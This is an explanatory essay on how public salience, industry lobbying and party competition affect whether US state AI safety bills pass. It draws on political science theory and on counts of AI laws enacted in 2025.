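# How public salience shapes which AI safety legislation passes or dies

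## What is public salience, and how can it be measured for an AI bill?

State legislatures in the United States have been writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019. Most of the bills that become law impose light duties and pass with little notice. One sets up a study commission, for example, and another bars faked videos of candidates close to an election. By contrast, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety precautions for the largest AI models, drew in technology companies, investors, members of Congress and Hollywood actors before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One possible explanation is that bills fail once the public pays attention to them. Others are that SB 1047 would have cost the companies it covered far more than a study commission does, that the decision fell to one particular governor, and that the bill had the drafting problems its critics described.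 Public attention is the hardest of these explanations to test, because people who follow AI policy use the phrase to mean several different things.

### Salience, support, elite attention and partisan conflict

Public salience is how much an issue matters to ordinary people when they judge politicians. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, whose work on business lobbying is the source of much of the vocabulary here, defined it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in the book review *Quiet politics*, 2011). The definition is relative because voters have limited attention. Salience is separate from support, which is the share of people who favour a policy when asked.

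Gun policy shows that a measure can have broad public support even when its issue has low salience. Public Pulse's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods*, a Stanford synthesis of nine national surveys from 2022 and 2023, puts support for background checks on all gun buyers between 74% and 92%, depending on the wording. *Gun Policy* (Newport, Neman and Fufunan, 2026), the same project's overview of gun opinion, found no question on which more than 15% of adults wanted looser laws. Yet when the polling company Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 said guns.

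Alex Kustov and James Dennison, two political scientists writing for Good Authority, treat gun control as a prime example of a popular policy that fails. They explain the failure by pointing to the "issue public", a small group that cares intensely about one subject, votes on it, gives money and writes letters. A national average does not show such a group, or which side stays interested. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of registered voters told Gallup that gun policy would be extremely important to their vote. By October the figure had fallen to 38%, according to Gallup's *Economy Is Top Election Issue; Abortion and Crime Next* (2022). The drop was larger among Democrats, from 65% to 39%, than among Republicans, from 54% to 44%. Congress passed a gun violence law in June, while attention was high, though the law stopped short of universal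 background checks. The timing is consistent with attention having produced the law, but one episode cannot establish that it did.

Elite attention comes from companies, lobbyists, experts, legislators and the specialist press. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, makes a similar distinction between the attention an issue gets from important political actors and its importance to individuals. Every large AI company can send a lobbyist to the hearing on a bill that almost no voter in the state has heard of. People who work on AI policy can easily mistake elite attention for public salience, since most of the people they talk to have read the bill.

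Partisan conflict is also distinct from salience. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on twelve issues. On AI, 51% said neither, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, the next highest. AI also received less than the 4% of mentions needed to make the published list of issues registered voters wanted candidates to discuss. So a fight over an AI bill can be bitter among those who follow it without dividing Democratic voters from Republican ones.

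Low salience today is not a reliable guide to salience next year. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) recounts that in March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the coming general election, yet within a few years it dominated British politics. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that salience is a matter of degree, and that politicians, scandals and campaigns change it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, partly disagrees, arguing that some issues, such as income tax and immigration, are characteristically salient almost everywhere, though their salience also rises and falls. It is not yet clear whether AI will be one of these issues. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once AI matters to voters, their concern will focus on unemployment, child safety or distrust of big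 companies, and may bear little relation to the actual risks. If so, "AI" could become a leading issue while the subject of a particular safety bill stays obscure.

### What polls can and cannot measure

The standard instrument is the open question Gallup used: what is the most important problem facing the country? *Who prioritises what* (2025) confirms that most surveys of salience still rely on it or on a close variant. The trouble is that the question mixes two quantities. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated them with a standard model of voting, in which a voter's satisfaction with a politician depends on a weighted sum of distances:

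U = a + B · Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ

Sⱼ is what the voter wants on issue j, Qⱼ is the politician's position on it, and bⱼ is the weight the voter gives that issue, with all the weights adding up to 1. B is negative, so the politician loses support as the distance between Sⱼ and Qⱼ grows. The exponent x allows large distances to count disproportionately, and a is a constant. The full model adds a term for everything else that sways the voter. Strictly, salience is the weight b. The size of the problem depends on the gap between what people want and what they are getting. An issue's importance as a "problem" is the product of the two, and voters name the issue with the largest product when pollsters ask for the most important problem.

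An invented voter shows what follows. The gaps are in arbitrary units.

| Issue | Weight | Gap, good times | Product | Gap, recession | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Healthcare | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| AI | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |

This voter names AI, the issue with the smallest weight, in good times but names the economy in a recession. AI then disappears from the poll even though neither AI nor the voter's view of it has changed. Wlezien found a roughly similar pattern in Gallup data from 1973 to 2000. Mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with Americans' dislike of Russia.

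Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two questions and found them strikingly similar. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (2010) concludes that the "issue" version does not accurately measure what drives votes either.

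The main alternative is to read out a list of issues and ask how important each one is. This produces much larger numbers. Guns got 38% on Gallup's list in October 2022, but less than half a percent in the open question in July 2026. The polls were almost four years apart, but the difference in format must explain much of a gap that large. As Kustov and Dennison point out, respondents can call everything on a list very important.

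For AI, the open-ended question has a further weakness: the numbers are tiny. Gallup's published table has no line for AI. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% between January and July 2026 and was below half a percent in most months. Half a percent of 1,200 people is six people, so concern could double without the poll detecting it. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may also be counted under unemployment. Still, AI clearly ranks below voters' main concerns. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' midterm priorities in October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

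Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, which must be measured separately from what voters actually care about. Culpepper argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and 6% chose AI or data centers. We have no comparable survey of state legislative staff, although state legislators decide most AI bills.

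### Press, hearings, lobbying and advertising

These polls all concern issues, and pollsters seldom ask whether people have heard of a given state bill. Advocates and opponents do commission polls on particular bills, but the pollsters usually describe the bill and then ask whether respondents support it, so the results measure support for the bill as one side describes it. To measure attention to the bill itself, researchers have to use indirect evidence.

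Press coverage is the most common measure of salience. Because nobody can survey US Supreme Court justices about which cases matter to them, Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, used whether a case reached the front page of *The New York Times*. Few state bills would appear there, so a count for an AI bill needs to include local papers and television. It also needs to keep the technology and policy press separate, because coverage there reflects elite attention. Coverage creates public interest but also follows it, since editors cover what they think audiences already want. Culpepper adds that outlets increasingly cover different stories, so a hundred articles may all reach the same segment of the public. Much of the coverage of a vetoed bill appears because of the veto, and only articles published before the decision can help explain it.

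Hearing records measure attention to a specific bill more directly. In California, the committee's written analysis lists the organizations that registered support or opposition, and witnesses testify by name. But counting names gives a trade association with hundreds of members the same weight as a three-person nonprofit, and one sign-on letter can add forty entries in an afternoon. The records also omit private contacts, such as a chief executive's call to the governor.

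Lobbying registrations show who paid to influence a bill, so they are good evidence of industry mobilization, meaning organized effort by companies to stop or change it. They are weaker evidence of how much each spent on the bill and whether they supported or opposed it. California requires employers of lobbyists to list the bills they lobbied on and report their total spending for the quarter, but doesn't require them to divide that total among the bills. Reporting rules differ by state, so comparing totals across states is risky.

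Campaign advertising comes closest to measuring public salience, because a group that buys airtime is betting that voters will respond. But a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates, can take an industry's money and advertise on immigration or crime if those issues move more votes. Its spending is then evidence of how much the industry cares about AI legislation, but little evidence of whether voters do. The advertisements also tend to run months after the legislature has voted.

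None of these four traces can substitute for the weight b in Wlezien's equation. Together, they can at least distinguish a bill with sixty registered opponents and no general press coverage from one that voters were calling about.

### Narrow, broad, light and heavy

Commentators often call AI bills "narrow" or "broad", terms that conflate two properties, scope and burden. Scope is the range of uses, systems and firms a bill covers. Burden is what the bill makes companies do, pay or risk.

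Suppose a bill covers any company that has spent more than $1 billion training a single AI model, and five companies qualify. It requires no licence or paperwork, but it makes each company pay for any harm above $100 million that anyone causes with its model, however careful the company was. It also includes a private right of action, so victims can sue without waiting for the state attorney general. The sponsor would correctly call this bill narrow. The general counsel of one of the five companies might call it the most dangerous AI bill in the country, and could also be right. A bill that makes every business label the chatbot on its website would reach far more companies, including banks, dentists and florists, but each could comply by adding a line of text.

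If the first bill fails and the second passes, sorting bills by scope alone would suggest that broad bills do better. Scope is easy to read from a bill's text, but burden has to be estimated, and the parties disagree about it because estimating exposure to lawsuits means guessing about accidents that have not happened yet. It also matters whether the burden falls on the developer that builds an AI system or the deployer that uses it on people, such as an employer screening job applicants.

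### Where a state bill can die

Most state bills that fail die in committee, usually without a recorded defeat. The chair may never schedule a hearing. In California, the appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and decide hundreds in one sitting, most without debate. A great many quiet bills die this way, which weakens the claim that quiet bills pass and noisy ones die. A study of only enacted laws and famous vetoes will miss these bills.

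A bill that gets out of committee needs a floor vote, then normally goes through the same steps in the second chamber. Floor defeats are uncommon because leaders tend not to call votes they expect to lose. The bill then goes to the governor, who can veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, which takes a supermajority in most states, but they seldom do.

The governor can also bargain. In New York, the governor may sign a bill once legislative leaders agree to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, on these terms in December 2025. A bill can lose much of what it requires this way and still count as a success in a tally of enacted laws.

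Legislators can also postpone, rewrite or repeal a law after it passes. The companies that opposed it still have lobbyists on retainer and every reason to keep asking for changes, while the public may have stopped paying attention, if it ever was. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and pushed back its start date in 2025, before any company had to comply.

### Frontier models and the missing federal statute

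The most heavily contested bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have often relied on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate it before releasing a model. But it is a rough proxy, because as training methods improve, a company can build a model of frontier ability with less computation than the threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

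States have taken up frontier AI safety because Congress has passed no general statute on it. The US constitution lets states legislate on safety and consumer protection unless federal law displaces theirs. A large state's rules can have effects well beyond its borders, because a developer that sells one model nationwide will rarely build a separate version for California. Companies object that they could face fifty different sets of rules. Many of them favour preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars state AI laws, or their enforcement, for a set number of years.

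## Why should public attention change what happens to a bill?

Legislators who vote on an AI bill nearly always hear from companies and advocacy groups, and only occasionally from voters. Political scientists have several explanations of what changes when voters get involved. They developed most of these by studying other issues, such as corporate takeovers and air pollution, and the explanations do not all predict the same effect.

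### Bringing more people into a fight

The oldest explanation concerns who takes part. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) imagined a quarrel between Tom and Dick that a third man, Harry, joins. Harry changes the quarrel whatever he does, because the balance of strength among three people is never the same as between two. Schattschneider called the participants the "scope" of the conflict, which is separate from the scope of a bill. A bill that covers five companies can start a conflict that involves half the state.

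The stronger side in a dispute wants to keep others from joining, so it will argue that the matter is private or purely local. The weaker side is losing, so it calls for help. Schattschneider called these efforts the privatization and socialization of conflict, and he thought pressure politics began when the losers of a private dispute appealed to the government. Others may join the stronger side, but the weaker side was going to lose anyway and risks little by asking.

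Schattschneider also thought that slow procedures widen conflicts, since every delay gives people another chance to agitate. A state bill goes through many stages, each of which can provide that chance. Conflicts also compete with each other for an audience. In his view, people trying to build up an issue had more to fear from a bigger, unrelated conflict than from a direct attack by their opponents. A war or a recession can draw public attention away from an AI bill even if the industry does nothing.

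He offered this as a way of looking at politics, and told his audience that nobody could prove a point of view. Still, it suggests a problem with judging the effect of publicity by counting how many publicized bills pass. If sponsors go public mainly with bills they are already losing, those bills will often fail even where the publicity improved their chances.

### Who has a reason to organize

Some people with a lot at stake in a policy do nothing to influence it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary article restating his theory. His example is a farmer who would gain from a tariff on imported crops. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. So he keeps his money, and other farmers reason the same way.

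The problem grows with the size of the group. In an industry of two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, but in a group of a million equal members, each gets only a millionth. A firm with much more at stake than the rest may lobby even if nobody helps, and the smaller firms then benefit for free. Large groups can organize too, but Olson argued that they need "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Doctors' associations offer journals and insurance, for example, and many unions have made membership a condition of employment, but people whom a product might one day harm have no such incentives.

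Congress has passed many laws that protect millions of people at the expense of a few companies, though Olson's model implies that such laws are unlikely to pass. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, an essay on American environmental policy, Melnick considers the model seriously incomplete. Environmental groups survived on small donations from people who wanted to save forests and rivers, and on staff who accepted low pay for the same reason. Melnick reprints figures that put Greenpeace's membership at 1.4 million.

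Melnick also doubts that business acts as a bloc. A regulation that raises costs tends to raise prices too, and a firm whose costs rise less than its prices makes more money. Large firms may also handle paperwork more easily than small ones. So an industry facing a bill can include firms that want it to pass.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, used the distribution of gains and losses to sort policies into four kinds. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test theories he thought misguided, chiefly the theory that industries capture their regulators. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the resulting book, gives his four types:

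| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits go to a few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

A tax loophole is an example of client politics. One company saves a fortune while every other taxpayer loses pennies, so only the company lobbies. A labour law that sets employers against unions is interest group politics, with lobbyists on both sides, and a pension scheme that nearly everyone pays into and draws from is majoritarian politics. Clean air laws are entrepreneurial politics, as is the hypothetical bill that makes five AI companies pay for large accidents. The companies know that they will pay, but the people the bill protects don't know that they are the ones who would be harmed. Such a bill needs a political entrepreneur to take up the cause of people who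 have not organized, and that entrepreneur has little to threaten anyone with if the public isn't following the issue.

DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Much of AI policy fits that description. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, drops Wilson's axes for a different reason and sorts policies by whether each side has an effective organization. Politicians choose who bears the costs when they write a law, so the distribution of costs is partly a result of the politics that Wilson wanted it to explain. This second objection matters for any test on AI bills, because a sponsor facing opposition from five companies can delete the right to sue and make the bill much less burdensome. A researcher who measures burden only in the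 final text would miss that concession.

### Quiet politics, and firms that make noise

Wilson's types help to predict who will fight over a bill. In Culpepper's account, whether business then wins depends on how much the public cares. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of his book on quiet politics, Culpepper (2010) found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

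Culpepper's main evidence concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He compared the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, tracing how each country arrived at them and interviewing people who took part. The rules ended up very different, but the review *Quiet politics* reports that the managers of large firms in each country got the rules they wanted, often over substantial political opposition. Culpepper found that the differences came from managers' preferences, and that neither the party in power nor the coalition of interests explained them.

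Takeover law doesn't interest most voters, so politicians and reporters rely on people who understand it, usually managers. Governments also refer technical questions to committees that include managers. A former chief executive chaired the Dutch committee that wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance in 1997. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange were represented on it, but unions were not. Companies then largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a classic failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was what they most wanted. Anyone measuring regulation by the number of new rules would have counted the code as a success.

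Executive pay is a contrasting case because voters who cannot follow takeover law can easily understand a bonus for a failed manager. In Morgan and Ibsen's account, after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss public learned how much managers earned even when they had plainly failed. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and gathered the 100,000 signatures they needed. Business opposition had little effect, and the initiative won 67.9% of the vote in March 2013.

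Business can also win when the public is paying attention. When Swiss campaigners proposed an inheritance tax, business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated the argument, and Culpepper accepts that it helped turn voters against the tax. German banks campaigned publicly for looser EU rules on how much capital they had to hold. They persuaded other businesses and unions that strict rules would cut off credit to small firms, and they got their way. Business was also largely united on executive pay but lost, so unity alone does not explain these wins. The difference is more likely that the banks and the opponents of the inheritance tax could point to sympathetic victims, which is hard to do for a cut in executive pay.

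Some firms seek public attention from the start. Onoda and Benoit's *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms* examines drug regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, using cross-national statistics on salience and about 150 interviews. When the regulator has better expertise than the companies, or when both sides are uncertain, companies have a reason to go public and regulators have a reason to keep things quiet. Agencies that had resisted business influence in private became much more exposed to political intervention once companies made their decisions controversial. This suggests that low public attention favours whoever has the expertise. For frontier AI that is mostly the developers, so Culpepper's version should usually apply.

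It is less certain how far his finding applies to American state legislatures. *In the Private Interest?* (Lee and McCarty 2019), a review of research on business in American politics, reports a small but growing number of credible studies showing business influence, but concludes that we do not really know whether business is disproportionately powerful.

If Culpepper is right that low public attention favours business, a quiet bill should pass mainly when business accepts it or fails to notice it. This greatly qualifies the claim that quiet bills pass and noisy bills die. A study commission passes quietly because no company objects to it. A bill that imposes heavy liability should do worse with equally little public attention, so its supporters should want voters to hear about it.

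### How voters could punish a legislator

Attention changes a legislative vote only if legislators expect voters to act on what they learn. To do that, according to the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, voters have to notice an effect, trace it to a law, and then trace the law to something their own representative did, such as a roll-call vote or committee work. The reading notes *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010) contrast this with a simpler rule, under which voters decide whether conditions are getting better or worse and reward or punish the party in power. The simpler rule is easier for voters to apply, but it gives an individual legislator little reason to worry about one bill.

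Legislators can deliberately make it hard for voters to connect an outcome to a legislator's vote. They can put an unpopular measure inside a long omnibus bill, or let a chair kill a popular one without a recorded vote. Safety laws also earn legislators little credit, because voters don't see the accidents these laws prevent. But if a company leaves the state and blames a safety law, voters can see the loss and look up who voted for the law.

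Even so, Arnold thought legislators would be foolish to ignore what he called inattentive publics, people who have an opinion but are not following the issue. An "instigator" can turn those opinions into votes. Arnold's model of an instigator was the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who labelled particular legislative votes as anticonsumer and relied on the press and rival candidates to spread the message. Melnick recounts that after Nader had shown several times that he could mobilize the public, he no longer had to do it regularly. Environmental groups copied him by calling the legislators with the worst records "The Dirty Dozen".

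A bill can therefore pass with hardly any coverage because legislators fear the coverage they would get for killing it. The usual measures of salience would not detect this fear. The theory also needs more testing. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* points out that Arnold's central claim has received little empirical attention despite its prominence.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small community of officials, companies and experts controls most policy areas for long periods, during which policy changes little. Its members depend on a favourable public image of the policy and on keeping decisions in friendly institutions. When the image worsens, critics take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government. The resulting coverage draws in more critics, and policy can change more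 in a few years than it had in decades. In their best-known case, civilian nuclear power, they coded magazine articles as favourable or hostile, tracked congressional hearings, and found that coverage turned hostile before the industry lost its protected position in the 1970s.

Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that most regulatory laws come from brief bursts of public agitation and achieve little, because the public then loses interest and the regulated companies gradually win over the regulator. Melnick describes how reformers in the 1960s and 1970s, who knew this argument, tried to write environmental laws that would survive the loss of interest by including strict deadlines, detailed rules and a right for citizens to sue. In Melnick's judgment, they largely succeeded. A similar right to sue in an AI bill, known as a private right of action, could help the law stay effective after public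 attention fades, which may be one reason companies fight it so hard.

### Does policy follow opinion more closely on salient issues?

Statistical studies mostly support the idea that public attention affects what happens to a bill. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy shifted significantly. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two-thirds of cases, and more often on salient issues.

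Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested the idea on US states in *Gay Rights in the States* (2009). Few polls question enough people in states like Wyoming or Vermont to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips estimated it from national surveys. They modelled how support varied with characteristics such as age, race, education and state, then weighted the results by the makeup of each state's population. They compared these estimates with state law on eight policies, including civil unions and protection from discrimination. States with higher support for a policy were more likely to have it, even after allowing for interest groups and general ideology. The relationship was considerably stronger for the more salient policies.

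Their 2012 paper, *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, extended the method to 39 policies in eight areas. It distinguishes responsiveness, where a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy as support for it rises, from congruence, where the state does what the majority wants. States were highly responsive but congruent only about half the time. A policy with 70% support might be more likely to pass than one with 60% and still fail in most states. Salience was among the strongest influences on how often states matched the majority.

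These are comparisons across policies, and no one assigned salience at random. Legislators may also act first and attract attention afterwards. A bigger problem for AI is that even the obscure policies in Lax and Phillips's sample were probably more familiar than a typical AI bill, because pollsters ask national samples about subjects that are already well known. The results give good reason to think that salience strengthens the influence of majority opinion, but they don't show how much attention an AI bill would need before that influence outweighed a determined industry's.

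### When attention sets the parties against each other

Attention can also make a popular bill harder to pass. If voters will reward the majority party for a law, the minority has a reason to block it, and more so the more voters care. Frances Lee, in *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), examined US Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators divided more sharply by party on issues the president had taken up. This held even for subjects with little ideological content, where senators' general beliefs would not have given them a reason to disagree. The minority's incentive to block matters most where it has the votes to obstruct. In a legislature that one party dominates, the minority can make a bill partisan but cannot stop it.

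Party competition had the opposite effect on clean air legislation. In 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie was the frontrunner for the Democratic presidential nomination and already identified with pollution control. President Nixon, hoping to take the issue from him, proposed legally binding national air standards. Muskie and his staff responded with a tougher law that included a 90% cut in emissions from new cars. Melnick describes a very similar contest in 1990, when congressional Democrats added to President George H. W. Bush's proposals and the White House threatened a veto before backing down. Both parties thought voters wanted cleaner air, and each wanted the credit.

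So many adults side with neither party on AI that neither has much of a reputation to defend on the subject. The parties could compete to propose stronger laws, as they did over clean air, but a prominent politician could also turn AI into a party issue quite suddenly. Leicht expects the politics of AI to be volatile.

### What a company gains by fighting a bill

A simple calculation shows how burden and attention interact. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that fighting a bill costs a firm $2 million and lowers the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If the bill would cost the firm $40 million, the fight saves it an expected $8 million (20% of $40 million), well above the $2 million it spends. If the bill would cost it $1 million, the expected saving is only $0.2 million and the firm should leave it alone. In general, a firm fights when

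d × B > c

where B is the burden on the firm, d is the reduction in the bill's chance of passing and c is the cost of the fight. Here the firm fights any bill that would cost it more than $10 million.

It follows, as Olson argued, that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Five firms facing costs of $40 million each and 500 firms facing $400,000 each have the same $200 million at stake. Any one of the five would pay for the whole $2 million campaign, but none of the 500 would, because each has an expected saving of only $80,000. Even though the 500 could cover the cost by paying $4,000 each, every firm would rather the others paid. So unless a trade association already collects dues from them, a bill that puts a small burden on many firms may meet less resistance than one that puts a large burden on a few, even if both cost the economy the same amount.

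Now add voters who favour the bill. Their attention alerts firms that might have missed it. It also raises the price a politician pays for siding with the firm, so the same $2 million buys a smaller reduction in the bill's chances. If p is the chance of passing without a fight and a is the chance that the firm notices in time, then a bill worth fighting passes with probability

p − a × d

The table applies this to the bill that would cost the firm $40 million.

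| Situation | Chance without a fight | Chance the firm notices | Points a fight removes | Expected saving from a fight | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters unaware | 60% | 50% | 20 | $8m, so it fights | 50% |
| Voters care a little | 60% | 100% | 15 | $6m, so it fights | 45% |
| Voters care a lot | 60% | 100% | 4 | $1.6m, so it stays out | 60% |
| Voters care a lot and the parties split | 50% | 100% | 4 | $1.6m, so it stays out | 50% |

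A little public attention hurts this bill because it alerts the firm without frightening many politicians. A lot of attention helps, unless it also starts a party fight, which erases the gain. Keeping the bill quiet helps its sponsor only if the firm isn't already paying attention. A large AI developer with lobbyists who read every relevant bill would certainly have noticed. The bill would then have had a 40% chance of passing if voters were unaware of it, and even a little public sympathy would improve on that.

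The firm would not fight the $1 million bill in any of these situations. Attention can still affect that bill through politicians, who may want to take credit for passing it or to deny it to someone else.

The calculation is incomplete. If voters side with the company, as Swiss voters did on the inheritance tax, attention makes the company's opposition more effective. A public campaign also costs more than a few meetings with committee staff. And companies seldom choose only between killing a bill and accepting it. Melnick notes that firms that expect regulation often support the least objectionable version. A company that cannot stop a popular bill may spend its $2 million lobbying for amendments. Attention then gets the bill passed, but the bill imposes a smaller burden than its sponsor wanted.

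### Predictions by burden and salience

The theories disagree most clearly about bills that would place heavy burdens on companies. If public attention itself kills bills, these bills should do better when the public is not watching. Culpepper's finding implies that they should do worse, provided that companies have noticed them and voters favour them. The useful comparison is between bills that impose similar burdens but receive different amounts of attention, because companies have more reason to fight burdensome bills at any level of attention.

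| | Low public salience | High public salience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Light burden** | Companies rarely bother to fight. The bill passes if a sponsor pushes it, though many die of neglect in committee. | Politicians compete for credit and the bill usually passes. The main danger is a fight between the parties. |
| **Heavy burden** | Companies usually kill the bill or cut it down to something they can accept. It passes intact mainly if they fail to notice it. | The outcome is uncertain. The bill does better than it would in silence if voters clearly favour it, and worse if companies win them over or the parties split. |

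## Do narrow AI bills pass more often than broad ones?

State legislatures enacted about one in eight of the AI bills introduced in 2025, and most of the resulting laws required nothing of AI companies. Broad bills that would have placed real duties on companies mostly failed. It is harder to say whether they failed because they were broad, since most people who count AI bills sort them by subject or by who has to comply, and none of the main counts includes how much attention a bill received.

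### What the bill counts include

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, keeps one of the fullest counts of AI bills. Its November 2025 report, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), counted 136 laws out of 1,136 bills that year. The report gives the share as 10%, but those figures work out to 12%. The final tally for 2025, in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, was 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, also 12%. In 2024, 99 of 634 bills became law, or 16%.

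MultiState defines AI bills broadly, including those on study commissions, budget items for AI education, driverless cars and facial recognition. It also slightly understates the passage rate, because New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts the pair as two bills when introduced but one law when enacted.

Another MultiState article, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, attributes the small share of AI bills enacted to disagreement among legislators and industry resistance. Both surely stop some bills, but MultiState also puts the passage rate for state bills on all subjects at under 15%, so the AI figure is close to normal and needs no special explanation.

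Of the 144 laws enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, usually of real people. Another 22 applied only to the government's own use of AI, and 27 contained no mandates at all. Only 28, or 19%, placed specific duties on private developers or deployers.

MultiState classed 21 of the 26 laws of this last kind in its November count as narrow, meaning that they covered one profession, industry or type of product. An Oregon law, for example, stops AI systems from using nursing titles. The five broad laws included California's frontier model law, SB 53, but also a Utah bill that only extended an existing law, and Texas's HB 149, which legislators passed after removing many of its private-sector duties. IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, from an association of privacy professionals, says the Texas law covers more kinds of organization than many recent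 bills but burdens them less.

Twenty-one narrow bills and five broad ones became law, but legislators may also have introduced four times as many narrow bills, so these counts don't show which kind passes more often. MultiState gives the number introduced for only one relevant group, about a dozen bills that would have put broad duties on deployers. None of the ones that targeted algorithmic discrimination, where software treats people unfairly because of race, sex or a similar trait, became law. Virginia's bill got furthest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

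If there were twelve such bills, each with the ordinary 12% chance of passing independently of the others, all twelve would fail about 22% of the time (0.88¹² ≈ 0.22). One year's record is therefore weak evidence that breadth hurt them. The following year strengthens that evidence. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a near total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including in Colorado, where legislators significantly cut back their 2024 law.

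Two estimates put the passage rate for bills affecting private companies below the 12% for AI bills in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' AI work, of which 20 (9.5%) had become law or cleared the legislature. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports a much larger pool of 589 private-sector bills in 2025, as counted by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of state lawmakers. MultiState's 28 laws would be under 5% of that pool. This second estimate is crude because the laws and bills were counted by different organizations, and NCSL's label may cover laws that MultiState put in other categories.

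The bills that passed also tended to require less. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the most common safeguard in the 2025 laws was telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and that legislators had moved away from requiring companies to assess their systems' effects. Requirements for internal procedures were often weak. Utah, for instance, offers a legal defence to companies that adopt certain policies.

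Counts of enacted laws show what kind of law gets through, but not how often bills pass. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, analysed 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 (12%) contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and these came from just 12 states. The total leaves out laws on driverless cars but includes 43 budget laws, some of which funded things like wildfire forecasting. Including so many budget laws makes the regulatory share look smaller, which supports Hayden's argument against the Trump administration's claim that states had created a damaging patchwork of AI rules.

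The number of AI laws counted each year depends heavily on the definition used. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100, while Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiState | 2025 | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
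| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Brennen | 2025 | AI laws, with data centers counted separately | – | 159 | – |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | AI laws | over 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% or less |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | AI laws, including budgets | – | 276 | – |

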